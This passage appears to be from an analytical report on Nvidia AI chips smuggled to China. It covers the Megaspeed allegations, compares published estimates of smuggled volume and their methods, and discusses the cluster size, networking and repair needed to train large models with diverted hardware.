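| Nvidia, after visiting more warehouses | December 2025 and later | "Substantially" all chips identified, with no figure for the extra warehouses | Grunewald |
| Two of eight data centre operators | Reported November 2026 | No Megaspeed hardware | Stanciuc |
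| Indonesian police, according to an unnamed official | 2026 | Unused racks and no AI chips | Soeriaatmadja |
| The same official | November 2026 | Most hardware sent to Indonesia, and much of it then to China | Soeriaatmadja |
| Megaspeed | November 2026 | No smuggling; a census of its chips to follow | Grunewald, Evertiq |

There is fairly good evidence that Megaspeed imported far more chips than Nvidia first reported, but the evidence that any of them reached China is thin, so 50,000 is not a reliable count of smuggled chips. The true number could be zero if Nvidia's later statements are right, or higher than 50,000 if someone moved chips after the audit or if the auditors counted replicas, as the inspectors in the Supermicro case allegedly did. Several of the figures come from one news organisation, so articles that repeat them are not independent confirmation.

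### Malaysia, the Entity List and Megaspeed's reply

Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November 2026 that it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, had re-exported any chips. It added that it had never cleared either company, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). The ministry presumably wanted to correct the impression that Malaysia had already investigated and found nothing. Malaysian customs could produce very useful evidence, since the official trail of the servers ends in Malaysia. But a smuggler would probably have declared the chips as something else, so a search for declared chip exports might find nothing even if the chips had left the country.

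Megaspeed has denied smuggling chips. Evertiq reports that on 12 November the company said it took its obligations under the export rules "extremely seriously", had cooperated with US authorities and had hired a US law firm to do a full inventory of its chips. Megaspeed did not say when the inventory would be finished or whether it would publish the result.

On 23 November BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for any application to sell to them. BIS cited "the significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the agency did not say a diversion had occurred. BIS also listed "7Road International" as another name for two of the Megaspeed companies. 7Road is a Chinese games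 company, so BIS seems to think Megaspeed's origins are still relevant.

The listing adds little to the evidence, because officials can act on a risk without showing that anyone broke the law. Commerce had been investigating for about two years, and acted a week after it had to defend its handling of the case in public. It may have had new information, but it also had political reasons to act.

### The claim about 240,000 chips

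The largest allegation, which Grunewald cites from The Information, is that Alice Huang herself helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments through Chinese companies. The Information based this on two people who know her. The Chinese companies reportedly moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. The Information also cited people familiar with a related Chinese company, who said that Megaspeed's chips were either rented to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia or "physically shipped" into China.

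Some of these 240,000 chips may be ones that Megaspeed imported, but nobody has said how many. Adding the missing 50,000 to the 240,000 may therefore count the same chips twice. Megaspeed cannot have been the only source if its imports were close to the 136,000 that Bloomberg found. Even if it had sent all 136,000 to China, other buyers would have had to supply 104,000. If 86,000 really were in Southeast Asian data centres when Nvidia looked, and stayed there, other buyers must have supplied at least 190,000.

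If the claim is true, it matters much more than the gap in Nvidia's audit. But it depends on two anonymous people, and "helped arrange" could mean anything from running the operation to introducing a buyer to a seller. Alice Huang has not been convicted of anything. The Singapore police questioned her and kept her passport for eight months, but did not find enough evidence to charge her even with a paperwork offence. However, they were not investigating shipments on this scale and had little access to records outside Singapore.

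### Counting by serial number

Inspectors independent of both Nvidia and Megaspeed could largely settle where Megaspeed's own chips are by checking their serial numbers. They would first need a list of every chip the company received. Nvidia's sales records seem to have missed 50,000 chips the first time, so the inspectors would also need shipping records from the server makers and import records from Malaysia and Indonesia. The Justice Department can demand the American companies' records, and may already have done so.

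The inspectors would then have to see the machines running and use software to read the serial number stored in each chip, since someone may have swapped the labels. They should also visit all the sites at about the same time, so that no one can move the same servers from one building to the next.

Testing the most serious suspicion would not require examining all 136,000 chips. If 50,000 were missing, a chip picked at random from the list would have a 63 per cent chance of being present. The chance that ten such chips would all be present is 0.63¹⁰, or about 1 per cent, so finding all ten would make it very unlikely that 50,000 were missing. CNAS calculated that detecting a 1 per cent loss would take 229 checks, which would be only a few days' work if the servers are in a handful of places. Some chips would be absent for innocent reasons, such as having been returned as faulty, but Megaspeed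 should have paperwork for those.

Megaspeed's promised inventory could meet this standard if the law firm worked from a list that Megaspeed had not written and let BIS choose which chips to test. A law firm normally owes its findings to its client, so an unfavourable result might never become public. The inventory is also likely to get harder with time, because Megaspeed's largest landlord has dropped it as a tenant, according to Stanciuc, and the company will presumably have to move any servers it kept there.

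## How large the total flow is

Nobody has published a similar serial-number check for Megaspeed or for the whole trade, so every total is an estimate. The most detailed comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate corresponds to about 466,000 chips, because many of them were Blackwells, which are more powerful than H100s.

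The estimate covers hardware that smugglers physically moved into China in 2024 and 2025. Leaving out 2023 probably makes little difference. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told a House committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. Industry sources had told him that large operations were running by early 2024 (Allen, in *Written Testimony*).

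Epoch AI estimates the flow of smuggled chips in two ways, reasoning that every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. The diversion method starts from indictments and press reports about chips that went missing outside China. The resale method starts from the number of dealers inside China and how much each sells. If the methods used unrelated evidence and gave similar answers, each would be a good check on the other.

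### The reported cases

The cases Epoch AI collected for 2024 and 2025 add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI left out attempts known to have failed.

| Alleged source | Chips | H100-equivalents | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro and Company-1 | About 80,000 | About 141,000 | All $2.5 billion of sales, with half the chips assumed to be B200s |
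| Megaspeed | 50,000 | About 111,000 | The gap in Nvidia's audit, with 80 per cent assumed to be B200s |
| Aperia and Li Ming (Singapore) | About 15,600 | About 15,600 | $390 million of servers |
| "Mike" and "William", two brokers | 7,200 | 7,200 | Press reports |
| Leslie Zhou | About 2,000 | About 2,000 | Press report of a $103 million sale |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 | About 1,600 | Reported case |
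| Janford Realtor and two small sellers | 466 | 147 | Indictment and press reports |

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of the total. Without them, about 30,000 H100-equivalents remain, and half of those come from the Singapore cases involving false paperwork.

The most certain entry is also one of the smallest. According to Epoch AI, the plea deal says that 1,776 of Hao Global's chips are believed to have reached China. At $28,000 to $50,000 each, they would have cost $50 million to $90 million, so a good part of the $160 million worth of chips in that case apparently never arrived.

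Epoch AI also treated Megaspeed and Company-1 as separate buyers with separate suppliers, which was reasonable in April. But in December 2026, prosecutors alleged that the Supermicro defendants had diverted servers partly for Megaspeed. Some chips may therefore appear in both large entries, though the public record does not show how many.

### From reported cases to a total

Epoch AI first reduces the reported figures, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. For Supermicro, it assumes that smugglers diverted $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of the servers, since the indictment says "most" of them went to China. For Megaspeed, it allows for anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips. It also applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a central value of 80 per cent and a range of 61 to 94 per cent. It then divides the result by the detection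 rate, with a central value of about 25 per cent.

The midpoints of these ranges give an estimate of about 610,000. Three-quarters of the Supermicro figure is about 106,000, half of the Megaspeed figure is about 55,000, and the other cases add 30,000, which makes 191,000. Multiplying by 80 per cent leaves 153,000, and dividing that by 25 per cent gives the estimate.

Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for every uncertain input, works out the total, and repeats this many times. In one run, the computer might count 60 per cent of the Supermicro chips and 10 per cent of the Megaspeed chips, with 70 per cent accuracy and a 40 per cent detection rate, for a total of about 220,000. In another, it might count 90 per cent of the Supermicro chips and 80 per cent of the Megaspeed chips, with 90 per cent accuracy and a 15 per cent detection rate, for a total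 of almost 1.5 million. The central estimate is the median of all the results, and the 90 per cent range leaves out the lowest and highest 5 per cent.

Epoch AI gets about 530,000 by this method, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The range reflects how unsure its researchers are about the inputs, so running the simulation for longer would not make it more reliable.

### The detection rate

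The detection rate matters more than any other input, and it has the least evidence behind it. The main text of Epoch AI's report gives its range as 10 to 80 per cent, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent. The central values are nearly the same, so the discrepancy mainly affects the low end of the estimated total. If 153,000 chips' worth of computing power is the right starting point, a detection rate of 80 per cent implies a total of about 190,000, while 60 per cent implies 255,000.

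To estimate what share of chip smuggling is detected, Epoch AI drew on research on tax evasion, where about 25 per cent is found, and corporate fraud, where about 33 per cent is. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades, such as drugs, because catching one regular smuggler can expose years of earlier shipments. Prosecutors with access to a company's invoices and messages can reconstruct sales that went unnoticed at the time. Tax authorities can audit a random sample of returns to find out what their ordinary work misses, but nobody has published a random check of exported AI chips. The figure of 25 per cent is therefore an analogy and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

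A cruder calculation makes the effect easier to see. It divides the reported cases by each of three possible detection rates. Because it omits Epoch AI's discounts for false reports and for individual cases, it gives higher totals than the full model would at the same rate.

| Cases counted | H100-equivalents reported | Total if 10% detected | Total if 25% detected | Total if 80% detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
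| All reported cases | 282,000 | 2.82 million | 1.13 million | 353,000 |
| All except Megaspeed | 171,000 | 1.71 million | 684,000 | 214,000 |
| All except Megaspeed, with only $510 million of the Supermicro servers | 59,000 | 590,000 | 236,000 | 74,000 |

The last row counts only the Supermicro servers that prosecutors specifically say went to China, which is probably too strict. It assumes those servers had the same mix of chips as the rest of the sales.

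The highest figure in the table is not credible. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total, including Chinese-made chips and chips rented abroad. Smuggled chips cannot plausibly account for all of that, so either the detection rate is well above 10 per cent or some of the large allegations are overstated.

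Using one detection rate for every case is also questionable. Dividing the Supermicro figure by 25 per cent means assuming that undiscovered schemes moved three times as many chips as that one did. They may have, but a $2.5 billion scheme is presumably harder to hide than a $5 million one. If investigators have found the only scheme of that size, and Megaspeed is left out, the Supermicro chips count once and only the other 30,000 need scaling up. The total is then 261,000 if investigators have found a quarter of the chips moved by smaller schemes, and 441,000 if they have found a tenth.

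When prosecutors announce a new case, the known share of the chips in China rises but the total number doesn't change. A researcher who keeps assuming a 25 per cent detection rate will still add four chips to the estimated total for every one in the indictment. A surprisingly large case can be a good reason to think that the trade is bigger than it seemed, but how much bigger is a matter of judgement. ChinaTalk's central estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 after the Supermicro charges.

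### The market inside China

Reporters have learned a good deal from Chinese dealers, who have to be visible to attract customers. Epoch AI summarises two investigations by American newspapers from 2024. In July, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in online marketplaces and directly contacted 25 of them. Many were selling dozens of chips a month. In August, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips and spoke to 11 vendors. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. The two newspapers probably found many of the same dealers.

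The Information produced stronger evidence of completed sales. According to Allen, its journalists interviewed people in eight separate smuggling networks in mid-2024, and each network provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 a chip, eight such networks would have sold at least 16,000 H100s.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that more than $1 billion of restricted chips had reached China in about three months, while the United States was blocking sales of the H20. A repost of its article, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, describes dealers openly advertising H100s and H200s on the Chinese social media platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu. Hundreds of traders and data centre suppliers used groups there to match buyers with stock, and one distributor said there was "no shortage".

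The Financial Times saw photographs and videos of products with Supermicro, Dell and Asus logos. The newspaper did not suggest that those companies knew about the sales.

Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion bought about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents, assuming 55 per cent were B200s. Its central estimate for all of 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents, an average of 120,000 a quarter. If that estimate is right, the newspaper found a little over a third of an average quarter's trade, or a smaller share if trade peaked while the H20 was unavailable. A reporting team with good sources could plausibly find that much, but this does not confirm the estimate.

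CNAS also tried to estimate how many chips the dealers had in stock. In online listings that gave a quantity, sellers of complete servers offered an average of about 1,200 chips and sellers of separate cards about 400. Together the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. Several brokers may advertise the same servers, and brokers can list chips they only hope to obtain.

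### How the resale estimate works

Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, as CNAS did. For 2025 it widens the range to 20 to 200, because fewer reporters were counting vendors. It assumes a vendor normally sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year, also following CNAS.

The range from 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor is so wide that an ordinary average would be misleading, so it is better to use the geometric mean, which is about 1,560. The geometric mean for the number of vendors in 2024 is about 75. Multiplying the two gives roughly 118,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom reporters could find, which raises the total to 144,000.

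In the actual simulation, vendors' sales rise and fall partly together, and a few very large vendors can raise the total considerably. For the months when the United States blocked the H20, Epoch AI allows a vendor to sell at a rate of up to about 40,000 chips a year. It chose that limit because Gate of the Era, a Chinese dealer, reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. At the average price implied by the Financial Times figures, this would be about 9,600 chips in three months, or a rate of 38,000 a year.

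The central estimate based on resales is 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It could be too high because brokers often sell to one another. If a server passes through three brokers on its way to a customer, each may truthfully tell a reporter that they sold it, and multiplying the number of vendors by sales per vendor will count it three times.

The estimate could also be too low. Epoch AI assumes that most chips go through visible dealers, partly because every diversion case it knew of involved middlemen. But it acknowledges that schemes with middlemen are easier for reporters to discover. A large technology company that set up its own shell company abroad would not need to advertise. The 82 per cent figure is therefore, in effect, another guess about detection.

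### Why the combined range is narrower

Epoch AI combines the two routes by taking a weighted average of their random draws, with more weight on diversion. The combined estimate is 660,000, although a weighted average of the two separate estimates, 530,000 for diversion and 700,000 for the other route, would be below 615,000. Epoch AI explains that the combined estimate is higher because both sets of draws include some very large totals, and averaging a typical draw with one of these raises the typical result.

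Averaging also narrows the range. The combined low end is 290,000, which is higher than the low end for either route (180,000 for diversion and 230,000 for resale). This narrowing would be right if the errors in the two routes were unrelated, because a draw that was too low for one would often be offset by a draw that was too high for the other.

But the errors are probably related, because both routes rely on the same newspapers and the same researchers' sense of what is plausible. William, Mike, Leslie Zhou and the two small sellers appear in both sets of evidence, and Epoch AI says some of the chips in the Financial Times report may be those in the Supermicro indictment. If both routes tend to be too high or too low together, the ranges should be averaged directly. With a weight of 60 per cent on diversion, for example, the central estimate would be about 600,000 and the range about 200,000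 to 1.9 million.

So 290,000 should not be read as a minimum. Epoch AI calls the total of reported cases "neither a ceiling nor a floor", but also says the true total is almost certainly above 300,000. The second statement is too confident, because it fits poorly with a model in which Megaspeed may have smuggled nothing and the low end of the range is below 300,000.

Epoch AI also estimated smuggling for each quarter by dividing its annual figure according to how many H100s Nvidia had produced a quarter earlier. The steady growth in these estimates through 2024 is therefore an assumption.

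### CNAS and ChinaTalk

The other two public estimates are from CNAS, which covered 2024, and ChinaTalk, which added 2025. The table gives 90 per cent ranges in brackets. Its CNAS figures are those Epoch AI used for comparison, which differ slightly from the rounded 140,000 chips that CNAS published.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Uses the CNAS estimate | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
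| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | None | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | None | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | None | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in numbers of chips. For 2024 and 2025 together, Epoch AI's chip count is about 25 per cent higher than the sum of the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures, but its total in H100-equivalents is almost 50 per cent higher. Epoch AI assumed that 83 per cent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were from the Hopper generation, compared with about 67 per cent in the CNAS model, and that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The Financial Times report and the Supermicro indictment are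 both evidence that Blackwells made up a large share in 2025.

ChinaTalk's total is slightly too high on its own assumptions. It counts each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100, although CNAS thought that about a third were the much slower A100s. Using Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS figure lowers ChinaTalk's total from 452,000 to about 415,000.

The three estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both built on the work of CNAS. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and used a similar method for its 2025 simulation. Aqib Zakaria, who made the ChinaTalk estimate, also gave Epoch AI feedback, and both estimates rely on the same Financial Times report and the same Supermicro charges. If CNAS was wrong about how many chips a typical dealer sells, all three totals are wrong in the same direction.

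Epoch AI previously suggested a much smaller trade. Its *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* said smugglers had likely brought in "tens of thousands" of high-performance chips, compared with about a million that Nvidia delivered legally in 2024. Its later *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* left smuggled chips out of the figures for China and referred readers to the CNAS researchers' estimate. Epoch AI added its own smuggling estimate to the ownership data on 30 April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, so those data are not a fully independent check on the April estimate.

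Tavenner's figure of more than 450,000 smuggled chips comes from an existing estimate. It is consistent with either Epoch AI's count of chips or ChinaTalk's total in H100-equivalents.

ChinaTalk made one independent check, of its figure for all Chinese computing power. Another of its writers estimated how much computing power Chinese developers would need for the models they train and run, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This gives some support to the total. But smuggled chips make up only about a sixth of it, so halving the estimate of them would lower the total by 8 per cent, which is far too little for the comparison to detect.

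Another possible check would be to subtract the chips with known owners from all the chips Nvidia has sold and see what is left, but the data are not yet good enough. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a mistake in how it had subtracted Oracle's chips from the rest. The correction lowered its estimate of the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, which is more than its central estimate of all the chips smuggled to China.

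### Official figures and later reports

No US agency seems to have published an estimate of the total. Kessler's remark about the tip of the iceberg implies that BIS suspects a large hidden trade, but he gave no number. Nvidia gave none either when it called smuggling "a drop in the bucket". The lowest published figure with any method behind it is therefore the bottom of the CNAS range, 10,000 chips in 2024.

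Officials do publish seizures, but these are small by comparison. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million of servers with AI chips bound from one Asian country to another, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). At the average price Megaspeed paid, that would be about 360 chips. The exporter had declared the servers as electric components, so Malaysia's statistics would not have recorded an export of servers if the shipment had gone through.

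Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade, which smuggling could produce in this way. At $34,000 to $42,000 a chip, that is roughly 75,000 to 95,000 chips, or up to a fifth of Epoch AI's central estimate. Some of the servers may have contained no AI chips, and some of the gap may have an innocent cause. But the figure could also be too low as a measure of the total, because it covers only one country and only goods that Chinese customs recorded as servers. It is the best available evidence of scale that does not depend on guessing how much smuggling is detected.

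Later press reports have mostly suggested larger numbers. Ferreira (2026), in *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, puts the trade in billions of dollars, but so does every estimate above. The Information's claim about 240,000 chips, relayed by Grunewald, would matter much more. If it is true and the chips arrived by the end of 2025, they alone equal about half of Epoch AI's central count. In that case, either the trade was larger than Epoch AI estimated or investigators have now found most of it. But the claim should not be included in a total until someone produces records.

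None of these estimates covers 2026, and it would be unwise to assume that the growth of 2025 continued. Epoch AI expected that the disruption of several large operations might reduce the flow, and the sharp rise in the price of smuggled servers by June is consistent with that. The new cases from Taiwan and Singapore involve at most about 8,000 chips, some of which may not have reached China.

### A floor, a centre or an order of magnitude

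The evidence supports a minimum well below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. The networks that spoke to The Information sold at least 16,000 H100s by mid-2024, and the Financial Times found about 24,000 chips in 2025. The periods do not overlap, so the two counts add up to 40,000 chips, or about 60,000 H100-equivalents. This minimum depends on the journalists having reported accurately and on the assumed prices being right, but not on a detection rate, the Megaspeed figure or the Supermicro indictment.

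The true total is very probably higher, since two groups of reporters are unlikely to have found the entire trade. Reasonable ways of counting give central estimates from about 250,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's 660,000 is near the top of that span, partly because of how it averaged the two routes. Its figure is a fair reading of the public evidence, but that evidence allows little more precision than "hundreds of thousands", so quoting 660,000 without the range greatly overstates what is known.

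These estimates are enough to reject the idea that smugglers bring in only a few chips at a time, but they are too imprecise for arguments that depend on the exact share of China's computing power that is smuggled. The high estimate of 700,000 is nearly three times the low estimate of 250,000.

Investigators could narrow the range by checking the invoices of Nvidia and the server makers, without inspecting data centres in China. At Megaspeed's average price, Epoch AI's central count implies that front companies and other buyers spent about $16 billion on diverted hardware in two years. Supermicro's sales to Company-1 and the missing Megaspeed chips make up at most $4.2 billion of that. If the central estimate is right, the remaining $12 billion or so should appear in the invoices as sales to customers with nowhere obvious to install the machines.

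## What it takes to combine diverted chips into a large cluster

The diverted chips would provide enough computing power to train a very capable AI model, even at the lower central estimates of about 250,000 H100-equivalents. But dealers in China mostly sold chips in lots of a few hundred or fewer, so a developer would have to buy many lots, connect the chips and keep them running without Nvidia's help.

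### From a stock of servers to a cluster

A standard H100 server contains eight chips joined by Nvidia's own links, which let each chip exchange about 900 gigabytes a second with the others. These links come with a smuggled server, but a buyer of loose cards has to manage without most of them. Some Blackwell systems extend the fast links to a whole rack of 72 chips, and a smuggler who breaks up the rack to sell the parts loses that advantage.

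Data travels between servers over a separate network, typically with one 400-gigabit port for each chip, which is about a ninth of the speed inside the server. A common design that lets every chip communicate at full speed uses about five 64-port switches for every 64 chips and three cables for every chip. For 32,000 chips, that comes to 2,500 switches and nearly 100,000 cables. Cheaper designs use fewer, but the chips then spend more time waiting for data.

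Those 32,000 chips would fill 4,000 servers drawing about 40 megawatts. Including cooling and other losses, the total would be about 48 megawatts at the ratio that Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses for large cloud companies, or 56 megawatts at the ratio it uses for everyone else. The 72-chip racks also need liquid cooling, which an ordinary server room lacks. Software is less of an obstacle, because anyone can download Nvidia's drivers and communication libraries, and China's leading developers already know how to split a model among thousands of chips.

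American chip controls cover most of the equipment inside a server and much less of the equipment outside it. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in January 2025, describes existing controls on computers, assemblies and components that contain a restricted chip. A replacement board with eight H100s is therefore as restricted as a server that contains them. In December 2024, BIS also added controls on some high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

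Switches, transformers and chillers contain no restricted AI chips, so these controls do not cover them. Other rules may still stop an American supplier from selling them, for example if the buyer is on the Entity List or the supplier knows that certain components are for a supercomputer in China. But Huawei and other Chinese companies make network equipment, and a substation can be built without Nvidia's products. A developer that has obtained 4,000 servers can therefore probably obtain the other equipment it needs.

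### Repair without the maker

Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, and independent firms have taken over the work. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story, reports that about a dozen small companies offered the service by July 2025, according to two of them in Shenzhen. One had repaired gaming chips for 15 years when it started accepting AI chips in late 2024, and was soon handling up to 500 a month. It advertised a room for 256 servers where it could simulate a customer's data centre to test its repairs. The other had switched from renting out chips to repairing them, and could handle up to 200 a month.

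The first firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) a chip, and the second charged about a tenth of the chip's original price. They replaced fans and broken parts, and diagnosed faults in circuit boards and memory. Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a faulty chip for free under a warranty that normally lasts three years, so owners in China pay more for maintenance. The extra cost is small compared with the $50,000 that one buyer reportedly agreed to pay for each H100.

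People in the industry told Reuters that a chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. If so, the two firms, which can together repair 8,400 chips a year, could maintain roughly 17,000 to 42,000 chips. This is some evidence that many restricted chips are in use in China, though the firms may not have been working at full capacity, and some of the A100s they repaired could have arrived before the ban.

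At the failure rates Reuters' sources gave, a cluster of 32,000 chips would have between 18 and 44 failures a day. In ordinary training, a single failure can stop the whole job until the operators replace the chip and restart from a saved copy. Interruptions are routine even with new chips and full support. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. The chips still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training, mainly because Meta automated the restarts.

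A Chinese developer could do the same, and could keep spare servers. At the failure rates Reuters reported, 1,600 to 3,900 chips, or 5 to 12 per cent of the cluster, would fail during a 90-day run, though some would be repaired and returned before it ended. Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The repair trade is good evidence against this as a general claim. It is weaker evidence about faults that appear only when thousands of chips work together, because a repair shop with a test bench can't replace the engineers who designed the system.

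BIS's May 2026 guidance on sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing those chips, according to Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*.

### How large a cluster has to be

Developers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. The number of chips needed is that total divided by the number of operations one chip performs in the time available. An H100 can perform about 1 quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers have traditionally used for training, and twice as many in 8-bit. Chips spend much of their time moving data, so 40 per cent of the maximum is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, one chip using 16-bit arithmetic performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (7.8 million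 seconds), and a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 chips.

| Operations | H100s needed for 90 days | H100s needed for a year | Server power for the 90-day cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 800 | 4 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 7,900 | 40 MW |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 302,000 | 75,000 | 380 MW |

The last row is an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest in a database of notable models that Our World in Data described in December 2026. The middle row is the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to control exports of a finished model, and until recently many people treated it as the threshold for a leading model. A developer can use a smaller cluster if it trains for longer, but a model that takes a year to train may be out of date by the time it is finished.

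Anthropic's statements suggest that many leading models need fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than this, including some that advanced the state of the art. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, quotes the further remark that many used "considerably less" and notes Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training.

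A cluster of 32,000 H100s, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025, has enough raw computing power to have trained most of the year's Claude models. But its owner might not have been able to train them. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believed it trained more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A developer without Anthropic's methods would need more operations for the same result. The training total also presumably leaves out the experiments that led to the final design, which need chips too.

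The strongest Claude models may be among the exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the statement was consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10²⁶ operations. He also halved his guess for the Claude Opus 4 models, from about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing power to 25,000. The original post argued that Anthropic's disclosure was bad news for plans to control AI by monitoring large clusters, since smaller clusters might soon be dangerous. Nesov replied that this depended on how much computing the more dangerous abilities require, which nobody outside the leading companies can say with much confidence. McCandlish concluded that regulation of large developers should start at 10²⁵ operations. A developer could reach that total in 90 days with only 400 servers.

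The 40-megawatt cluster of 32,000 H100s is much smaller than the largest data centres. In November 2026 Epoch AI ranked Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first by power for computing, with about 1,037 megawatts, 26 times as much as the cluster. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, was second with about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was third with about 824. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than 40 times the cluster's capacity.

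These comparisons are rough. The power figures are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about one in five to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4. It also warns that a company does not necessarily devote a whole site to one training run. Much of a giant site may be running finished models for customers. Epoch AI's definition of a data centre also covers neighbouring buildings that "may or may not be networked together". The record for the largest site also rose from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025, according to Epoch AI.

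In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to define a large cluster. It set limits for approved data centre companies at the cluster size it expected to be about a year behind what the most advanced models would need. Converted from total processing performance (TPP) to H100s, the limit for each company in each country rose from 40,000 in early 2025 to 270,000 at the end of 2026. But 270,000 H100s could perform 8.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, far more than most of the Claude models needed. To keep other countries a year behind, officials would have had to set much lower limits or rely on American developers having better algorithms.

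### The 1,700-chip exemption

The same rule exempted small orders, and critics worried that smugglers would use the exemption to assemble a large cluster. Each buyer could order up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year under the exemption, or about 1,700 H100s. It covered most of the world outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, these orders did not count towards the cap of roughly 50,000 H100s for each middle-tier country. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the exemption as a way to streamline licensing.

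Under the limit of 1,700 chips per buyer per calendar year, 59 buyers could have accumulated 100,000 H100s in a year, and 19 could have accumulated 32,000. A buyer who ordered in December and again in January could have had 3,400 within weeks, so 30 such buyers could have reached 100,000. Anthropic's *Securing America's Compute Advantage* valued 1,700 H100s at roughly $40 million, so 59 orders of that size would have cost about $2.4 billion.

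Anthropic asked for a lower limit. It told the government in March 2025 that the thresholds served legitimate commerce but "also pose smuggling risks", according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls Conditions* (2025). It feared that buyers would make repeated purchases just under the limit to avoid scrutiny, according to Maginative's *Anthropic Backs US AI Chip Export Controls with Key Recommendations*. Some officials had similar doubts, and The Express Tribune reported that the Trump administration was considering a reduction to 500 chips, which would have meant that someone needed 200 buyers to collect 100,000 chips.

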